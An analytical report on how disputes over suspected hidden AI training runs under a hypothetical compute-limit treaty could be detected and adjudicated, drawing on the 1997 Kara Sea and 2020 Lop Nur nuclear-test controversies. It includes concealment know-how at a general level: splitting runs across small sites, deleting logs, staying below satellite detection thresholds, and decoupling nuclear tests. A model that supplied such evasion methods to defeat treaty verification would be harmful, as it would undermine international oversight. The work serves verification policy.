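# How a dispute over a suspected hidden AI training run could unfold and be adjudicated

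## Hidden training runs and the agreements that would forbid them

A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters of an AI model, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid runs above a certain size, or allow them only under monitoring. A hidden training run is a run that exceeds the agreed limit and that a state has not declared, whether at a secret site or a known one.

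No treaty limits training runs today, so a dispute over a hidden run would arise under a future agreement. Most of the evidence on how it might go comes from nuclear tests, biological weapons and chip smuggling. The literature on AI agreements has concentrated on how to catch a violator. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the monitoring methods in eight proposals and asked where each would stop working. Their analysis ends at detection, and they leave to later research what should trigger a response and how the parties would settle a disagreement.

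### What a training run needs

During training, a program feeds a model huge numbers of examples and adjusts the parameters, over and over, so that the model's output improves. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, so every round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a run. (FLOP per second, a different quantity, measures how fast the hardware works.)

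The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which are commonly measured against the Nvidia H100. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which means each number is stored in 16 binary digits. A chip or cluster with the capacity of one H100 counts as one H100-equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that price, 10,000 of them cost a little over $300 million, excluding the building. They also draw about 10 megawatts continuously, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that cooling equipment has to remove. The project also needs people to build the site, keep it running and design the training, and any of them might reveal it.

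Four quantities give the size of a run:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A training run always uses less than 100% of its chips' capacity, because chips wait for data, wait for each other and break down. At 40% use, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18, operations per second. At that speed, a run reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 292 days. With ten times as many chips, it would take a tenth of the time.

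The formula is harder for an outsider to apply to somebody else's data centre. Satellite pictures and power readings may give a fair idea of how many chips there are and how long they have been running, but an outsider cannot see what share of capacity is used. The same cluster takes 390 days to reach 10^26 operations at 30% of capacity but only 234 at 50%. The formula is more reliable for setting an upper limit on the computation a site could have done. Even at full capacity, 10,000 H100-equivalents need 117 days to reach 10^26, so a state accused over a site of that size that opened three months ago has a strong defence. That defence would be weaker if the accuser suspected training at 8-bit precision, where an H100 works roughly twice as fast. An agreement would have to specify how to count 8-bit operations.

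### Why the drafts limit computation

The drafters worry about what a model can do, but a limit on computation is easier to apply in advance and to verify than a limit on capability. A model's abilities emerge from an automated process, and a developer learns them by testing the finished model. A rule against dangerous capability would therefore apply only once the dangerous model existed, and checking it would require access to the model that a cheating state is hiding. Developers can estimate computation before a run begins, and computation requires physical things that outsiders can count or trace. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, base their case for verification on the thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips that frontier development requires.

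Computation is still an imperfect proxy for how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they propose a low limit for that reason. Algorithms and data also improve, so a run of fixed size yields a more capable model each year, and a limit that looks cautious at signing may be lax five years later. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which is much harder to check than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect instead that the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they show that finding hidden facilities is the first part of policing an agreement to fail as the limit falls.

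### Where the drafts set the limit

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires it to be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they examined. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the same 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% use.

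| Draft | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the forbidden level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The forbidden levels differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what an accuser would have to find. Under the strictest draft, a mid-sized cluster could commit the violation over a long weekend, perhaps before an analyst had looked at the first satellite picture. Scher and colleagues compensate by controlling the chips: nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips at 40% use would need about five years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster above the 16-chip limit is itself a violation, so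 the accuser doesn't have to show that anyone trained anything on it.

Miotti and colleagues would also cap processing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. Those limits equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster at Miotti's limit, running at 40% utilization, would take about eight years to reach the forbidden 10^27 FLOP, so a state in a hurry would break the speed rule long before the size rule. At Aguirre's limit, the same run would take less than ten months.

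A limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid a repeat of some training runs that developers have already carried out. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models date from 2025, and anyone can download them. A limit of 10^25 would allow both runs. Firm figures for the largest runs are scarce because developers often do not publish them. But a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents can pass 10^26 in a month, so under a limit at that level the leading developers would probably declare runs routinely. Inspectors would then spend much of their time on lawful runs, and a hidden run would have plenty of legitimate activity around it. A government would need a very large cluster or a very long time to break a limit of 10^27, but not to break the lower ones.

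### How far the United States and China have gone

Any agreement of this kind would need the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In the autumn of 2026 they began to discuss AI risk more regularly, though their proposals were much more modest than limits on training. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. China's official list of results includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House also announced both (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree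 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that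 a further meeting was planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has announced a limit on training runs, a duty to declare them or a right to inspect them. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, but it does so alone, through export licences, and a buyer can comply with those rules while training a model of any size.

The incident channel comes closest to being part of the process a dispute would need, but it is still mostly undefined. In mid-November the public record did not show who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As Bessent has described it, each government would use the channel to warn the other about a serious incident with its own models. A state that suspects a hidden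 run would instead want to ask about the other side's models, and nothing announced so far obliges anyone to answer. Still, once officials are using the channel for warnings, they could later use it for questions too, which would be easier than setting one up in the middle of a crisis.

### The model agreement

The drafts differ too much to serve as a common basis for comparison, so the later sections use a simple invented treaty, the model agreement. It forbids undeclared training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires states to accept monitoring of declared runs of that size. All the computation that goes into one model counts as a single run, even if it is split across sites or interrupted by pauses. The threshold is illustrative. It lies between the levels the drafts forbid and makes the arithmetic easy, but there is no evidence that models become dangerous at that particular point.

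The model agreement is more permissive than any of the four drafts in one respect, because it allows declared and monitored runs of any size. The parties therefore only need to argue about whether a run took place, whether it passed 10^26 and whether the state declared it, not whether the model is dangerous.

A state could break the agreement in three ways, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

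It could build a secret site. The accuser then has to find a facility that the accused says does not exist or describes as something else, such as a warehouse or a factory. Finding it is strong evidence for the accusation, because an innocent owner would have had little reason to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state works at concealment, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. That range is a problem for the model agreement because the small end reaches 10^26 in under ten months and the large end in about 29 days.

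A state could instead make an undeclared run at a known site. The building, the chips and the power bill would all be known and lawful, so the parties would dispute what the chips were doing. Data centres also run finished models for their users, which is called inference, and from the outside this may look much like training a new model. A state might also declare a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the agreement does not require it to, and then quietly let the run continue past the threshold. Satellite pictures are of little help in either case, so the accuser would need records from inside the site, measurements on the chips or a witness.

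Or it could split the run across sites. Ten facilities with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would draw about one megawatt per site, and at 40% use each would contribute 10^25 FLOP in 292 days. Together they would reach the threshold, though no single site would come near it. But chips working on one model must keep exchanging their results, which is slow over long distances. If the delays cut the share of capacity used to 30%, the run would take another 98 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list training methods that need less communication among the trends that will make any threshold harder to maintain. An accuser in this case has to show both that the sites exist and that they were working on the same model, and the second may be much harder to prove.

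Whichever of these a state suspects, the dispute would go through much the same stages. It starts with a signal, such as odd electricity use, missing chips or a model that is suddenly better than it should be. The state that raises the suspicion, the accuser, may have detected the signal through its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence collection). The accuser has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, since the signal may have an innocent cause. It can then send the accused a clarification request, a formal question that usually carries a deadline, and the accused can answer fully, answer in part or refuse. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection of the suspected site, a tool that Scher and colleagues include in their draft. Somebody then has to rule on what the inspectors found, or on what to conclude if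 they never got in. If nobody can, the accusation is neither proved, disproved nor withdrawn, and the two states have to continue under the same agreement.

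## Two disputed test-ban events: the Kara Sea in 1997 and Lop Nur in 2020

One dispute over the nuclear test ban went through several of these stages and ended. In August 1997 US officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon on an Arctic island, and they demanded an explanation from Moscow. In November, 80 days after the event, the CIA conceded that the event had not been nuclear. In February 2026 the United States made a similar accusation against China over a June 2020 event near the Lop Nur test site, and that dispute is still open.

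The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Russia, China and the United States had all signed it before the two events. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a network of stations that detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactivity. The CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. But the treaty's rules on clarification and inspection apply only once it is in force, so in both disputes everyone outside the accused state had to investigate from a distance.

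### How seismologists locate and identify an event

An underground explosion or an earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the rock. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and move at roughly 8 kilometres per second over the distances relevant here. S waves shake the rock from side to side and move at about 4.6 kilometres per second. The P wave arrives first, and the gap between them grows by about 9 seconds for every 100 kilometres. A gap of 65 seconds means the source is about 700 kilometres away.

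One station's gap gives a circle of possible locations. A second station usually narrows these to two points, and a third shows which is correct. Some stations are arrays of many sensors spread over several kilometres, which can also measure the direction a wave came from. When the signal is faint, the arrival times are hard to read and few stations record it, so the location is imprecise.

To work out the cause, seismologists compare the strength of the P and S waves. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, which makes strong P waves and weak S waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger S waves. Analysts measure the ratio of P to S, usually at high frequencies, and compare it with the ratios of known explosions and earthquakes in the same region. They can use the ratio to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but to tell a nuclear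 explosion from a quarry blast, an accuser needs radioactive particles or gases, an inspection, or intelligence about the site.

A state can also shrink the signal by setting off the weapon in a large underground cavity, where most of the energy raises the gas pressure and less of it shakes the surrounding rock. Weapons scientists call this decoupling. The United States tried it in a Mississippi salt dome with a test named Sterling, as Rodgers and Bermudez recount in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The best result on record, also in salt, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, takes that figure from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for hard rock.

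Tunnels are easier to dig than round caverns but muffle an explosion less. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*, reports a muffling factor of 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on experiments with chemical explosives. Kitov also estimates that hiding a test of about 1 kilotonne requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that in hard rock the vaporised material may seep out through cracks and reveal the test. Thick salt seals much better than hard rock.

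### The Kara Sea, August to November 1997

In the summer of 1997, US intelligence had reasons to watch Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Russia had not tested there since 1990, but its atomic energy minister had recently visited, and satellite photographs showed technicians lowering test equipment into the ground and cables running from the holes into nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a Washington Post account of the affair, quoted an intelligence analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. On 14 August, an Air Force plane with radiation detectors flew downwind of the site and found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

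On 16 August seismic stations at Norilsk, in Siberia, and in Norway, Finland and Sweden recorded a small event. Their signals went to a data centre that the Pentagon had built in Arlington, Virginia, as a prototype for the future treaty. In about an hour the centre's computers placed the event at sea, more than 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) from Novaya Zemlya, and ruled out the test site. A more thorough analysis two days later confirmed this.

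The CIA's alert to policymakers on 18 August nevertheless put the event at the test site. An interagency committee of about ten specialists, chaired by the CIA, had set aside the Russian and Swedish signals because it considered those sensors badly calibrated. From the remaining signals, it judged that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the site. The timing also worried the committee, because the event occurred close to 5 a.m. at the site and past Russian tests had also occurred close to the hour. The alert omitted the committee's uncertainty about the location and listed the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test, an error that intelligence officials later told Smith they could not explain.

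The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow made a similar complaint at the Foreign Ministry. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event looked "quite confidently located offshore". The Washington Times broke the story of the suspected test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, and on 27 August the administration released a statement prepared in case of a leak, which described an event "with explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range. Russia denied having tested and said that its technicians had carried out weapons experiments without nuclear fission, much like those the United States was conducting in Nevada.

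By then the seismic evidence clearly pointed to an earthquake. The event had happened about 130 kilometres from the test site, beneath the floor of the Kara Sea. A Los Alamos report, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event as viewed from GSN* (1997), uses records from only two stations, one in northern Finland and one on Svalbard. The gap between P and S waves at the Finnish station put the event at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. By the rule above, that distance changes the gap by about 7 seconds, which is easy to read off a clear record. The Svalbard record then placed the event under the sea. The ratio of P to S waves matched those of earthquakes in the region and was well separated from those of past explosions at Novaya Zemlya. A small aftershock had also followed at the same place a few hours later, as often happens with earthquakes.

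In a classified report in early September, the CIA's committee accepted the offshore location and found no link between the event and the activity at the site. The public position took longer to change. The head of the Arlington centre planned to say in a conference talk that the event was most likely an earthquake, but the organisers dropped the talk after Defense Department officials objected. In mid-October the National Security Council's director for defence programmes still told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive".

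George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had meanwhile asked four outside experts to review the evidence. The CIA published their conclusions on 4 November in a one-page statement, *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site on Novaya Zemlya* (1997). The panel concluded that the Kara Sea event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, but said the seismic data could not establish whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out "nuclear weapons-related experiments" at the site in mid-August, but did not say publicly whether those experiments had stayed within the ban. The CIA defended the speed of its first alert and did not mention the wrong coordinates.

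The panel's reluctance to call the event an earthquake is hard to explain. One of its members, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith in October that this "was not an ambiguous event" and that it was an earthquake. An intelligence official gave Smith a better reason for caution, saying the agency had few records of earlier earthquakes in that area and wanted positive evidence. *Testing the CTB Regime*, an Arms Control Association editorial from the time, called the panel's wording an evasion that made the monitoring system look weaker than it was. The editorial has the better case on the seismic evidence. The CIA had also searched for signs of a test at sea, such as drilling, radioactivity or the sound of an underwater blast, and had found none.

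The real activity at the site probably misled the analysts by making them expect a test. When a signal came from roughly the right direction on the right day, they treated the coincidence as confirmation. But according to the editorial, about 50 natural events stronger than this one occur worldwide each day. An agency that watches several busy sites for years should expect activity at one of them to coincide with an earthquake now and then.

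### Lop Nur, June 2020

The accusation against China came more than five years after the event. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. DiNanno also said China had prepared for tests of "hundreds of tons". Liang calls this the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations under the CTBT. In earlier reports the US had raised only "concerns", among them heavy digging at Lop Nur, the use of explosive containment chambers and interruptions in the data from monitoring stations on Chinese soil.

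China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before turning to China. Such a motive doesn't make the accusation false, but it made the accusation easier for China to dismiss.

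Christopher Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague at the State Department, gave the technical details on 17 February at a think tank in Washington. The event occurred at 09:18 GMT with a magnitude of 2.75, and a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, some 450 miles (720 kilometres) away, recorded it. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Newsday reported that Yeaw used a weaker phrase, "a probable explosion", in a speech in Geneva.

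On 6 February Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found the change hard to explain, but the two statements may be compatible. In the first, Floyd was responding to talk of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. In the second, he referred to a precise time, which Yeaw made public the same day.

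Floyd also gave the network's threshold, about 500 tonnes of TNT, and said that both events were far below it. A detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring method can reliably find, but the CTBTO's figure is really for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test, since its stations record much smaller ones. The figure also varies by location. Liang cites a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory which found that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old ones. That lower threshold would cover the 2020 event if it came from the old test site, but whether it did is disputed.

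The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are both more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, also found a signal from the region but said it could not locate it precisely. The signal's P waves were strong relative to its S waves, as they would be in an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

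Satellite images are weak evidence for either side, because a well-hidden test would have looked much the same as no test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They point out that Lop Nur is large and that China could have tested elsewhere, or in that tunnel without visible signs.

Kitov searched the seismic records for weaker events using waveform cross-correlation, which compares the incoming signal with recordings of earlier events from the same area and can find events about ten times weaker than standard processing does. For 21 to 23 June 2020, the method produced a list of 30 small events in the wider region, 12 of them on the 22nd, where the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one, which was much too strong to be the suspected test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. GMT, and most came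 from places with a history of such events, so Kitov suspects mining and other industry. The list was generated automatically, and no analyst has reviewed it. Still, it shows how much ordinary activity an accuser has to rule out for events this small.

### How large the explosion could have been

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with an empirical formula. A common one for hard rock is

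mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

where mb is the magnitude measured from P waves and Y is the yield in kilotonnes of TNT. For a magnitude of 2.75, log10(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27. That makes Y about 0.0054 kilotonnes, a little over 5 tonnes, if nothing muffled the explosion. With a decoupling factor of 70 the true yield would be about 380 tonnes.

The formula gives only a rough estimate here, because seismologists derived it from much larger explosions and did not fit it to Lop Nur. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami work group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests that China conducted there between 1990 and 1996. The formula gives a yield of about 4 kilotonnes for the smallest of these, some 700 times the estimate for 2020. The formula's constant also depends on the rock, and lowering it from 4.45 to 4.25 raises the 2020 estimate from 5 tonnes to 10.

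The US estimate is also 10 tonnes. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, reports that Yeaw gave this figure for a nuclear explosion in direct contact with hard rock, or 5 tonnes for a conventional explosion. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes. The table shows these estimates multiplied by the published decoupling factors.

| Yield without muffling | Tunnel (factor 5–10) | Cavity in hard rock (20–40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
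|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes (NORSAR, low) | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 5.4 tonnes (formula above) | 27–54 | 108–216 | 380 |
| 10 tonnes (US estimate) | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 tonnes (NORSAR, high) | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

The salt column is probably the least relevant. According to Liang, China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, although Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and therefore well suited to decoupling. Without that column, the yields still range from 15 to 600 tonnes, and what China could have learned depends on the yield. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield devices, while larger ones help improve weapon designs.

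All the figures in the right-hand columns assume that China muffled, or "decoupled", the explosion, which the seismic record cannot show. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis published in August by a German research institute, comes close to circular reasoning. It multiplies the 10-tonne estimate by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, then treats the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. But an analyst would assume decoupling only after deciding that someone was trying to hide a test. Without that assumption, a small chemical blast is enough to explain the signal. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science that the signal "could feasibly come from a chemical explosion of only a few to several tons" (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

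SWP's second argument deserves more attention. A cavity that collapses shortly after an explosion produces a second, delayed signal, and SWP interprets the two events, 12 seconds apart, as an explosion followed by such a collapse. But the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and a cavity collapses where the explosion was. The location errors for such faint signals may well be that large, but if so, SWP cannot claim, as it does, that the event lay beneath the test site. Yeaw also spoke of "a singular explosion". SWP concludes that the available evidence is inconclusive, though it thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously.

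The best argument for the US position rests on evidence that outsiders have not seen. Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the accusation highly credible and reasons that officials could only have learned of preparations for larger tests from intelligence. According to a Washington Post report of 9 March, relayed by United24 Media, US agencies believe China conducted a series of very small tests. That may be right, but Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had anything beyond the seismic readings, and Ford is not neutral, since he has long argued that the United States should conduct small tests of its own.

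Washington has since been "quietly holding talks" with Beijing about China's arsenal amid doubts over its compliance, according to a September Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment directly with the suspicion about China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The experiment may help analysts interpret future faint signals, and perhaps re-examine the one from 2020.

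### Why the Kara Sea case closed and the Lop Nur case has not

Much of the difference comes from the size of the signal. The Kara Sea event had a magnitude of about 3.6, large enough for stations in four countries to record it. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the amplitude, so its waves were about seven times as strong as those of a 2.75 event at the same distance. Larger events in the Lop Nur region can also be studied. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that it resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. Size would matter similarly in an AI dispute, because several states could observe a training run at one 100-megawatt site for themselves, while a run split among ten one-megawatt sites would be harder to observe.

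In 1997, open data allowed people outside the US government to correct it. Norwegian and British scientists could work out the event's location themselves, and they had no stake in defending the CIA's alert. The most useful records on Lop Nur are in closed archives. Paul Richards, a Columbia University seismologist who had criticised Washington's handling of the Kara Sea case, told Science that China's own earthquake network surely has data that could settle the question. The United States may also have intelligence that would settle it. The AI drafts would need to provide for shared records of power use and chip activity before any dispute began, because no worldwide public network records what data centres are doing.

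The Kara Sea case also had a second independent measurement, from the Svalbard station, which agreed with the Finnish one. The public case over Lop Nur rests mainly on one station, at Makanchi. Several groups have analysed its signal, but a weakness in the recording affects every analysis. SWP mentions that national stations also recorded the event but gives none of their data. In a dispute over a training run, a chip shipment record that agreed with a satellite picture would be stronger evidence than five more analyses of the same picture.

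The two cases also differed in timing. In 1997 the first correct location was available within an hour, and the plane with the radiation detectors had flown before the event. The United States accused China five years and seven months after the 2020 event. Xenon-133, one of the gases that monitors look for after a nuclear test, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so none would be left to find by then. An inspection could still search for a cavity or damaged rock, if the treaty were in force and the inspectors knew where to look. In the case of AI training, the operators of a very large cluster could pass the model agreement's threshold within a month, then delete the logs and put the chips to lawful work, so a state that suspects a hidden run would have to ask about it within weeks.

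## Unexplained electricity use as a ground for suspicion

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test that nobody suspected, but a data centre gives off no comparable signal, so an accuser has to look for it. Electricity use is an obvious place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or 120 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip.

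### What a data centre looks like from outside

At a data centre, a substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the power lines, and cooling equipment carries the heat away. Much of this equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogues AI data centres from satellite pictures and public records. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation nearby. In China the substation often has a building over it, but the cables coming out are still visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

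A data centre's electricity load also stays high and nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day. Satellites cannot measure that load, so an accuser would need the utility's records, obtained through cooperation or espionage, or its own sensors on the grid.

A third method is thermal imaging. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is difficult to mask. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that operates thermal satellites, released an image of a huge bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image was sharp enough to show heat from individual cooling systems and substations. Thermal imaging can therefore find a large computing load, but the load may have nothing to do with AI.

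### From megawatts to FLOP

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI works out the capacity of one unit from the number and size of its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and allows for heat that does not come from the computers. For one building at a Google data centre in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The bigger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Its analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

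The next step, from power to computation, depends on which chips are inside. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures that work out at 1.2 kilowatts today and 0.44 in 2028, when newer chips will have joined the old ones. (Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision, so a count at 16-bit precision could differ somewhat.)

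Suppose an accuser learns that the computing equipment at a site drew a steady 30 megawatts for 120 days. If the site holds H100s and spent the whole period on one training run at 40% of capacity, the run just passed the model agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With the Huawei campus's mix of chips, the run reached only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit. With Google's projected mix, it reached nearly 3 × 10^26. So even if the accuser knew that the chips were training a model, the electricity reading alone would not show whether the run broke the agreement.

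Electricity records are more useful for ruling out a training run than for proving that one happened. With chips running at 40% of capacity, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time and uses about 84 gigawatt-hours, however many chips or sites share the work. At full capacity, the minimum is about 34 gigawatt-hours. If reliable meter readings show that a site with only H100s has used less than that since it opened, the site cannot have completed the run at 16-bit precision.

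### How small a site an accuser can find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of four sizes. The table shows their description of each facility and how long it would need to reach the threshold at 40% of capacity.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years |
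| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10–12 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 100–120 MW | The same equipment on a much larger scale | 29 days |

The change between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents matters most. A site with 10,000 fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 can use cooling equipment that would not attract attention.

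The main evidence for a detection threshold near 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). From this and the cooling evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that size. They warn that the figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The sample also had only four sites below 10 megawatts and none between 3.2 and 10, so it can't locate the threshold precisely.

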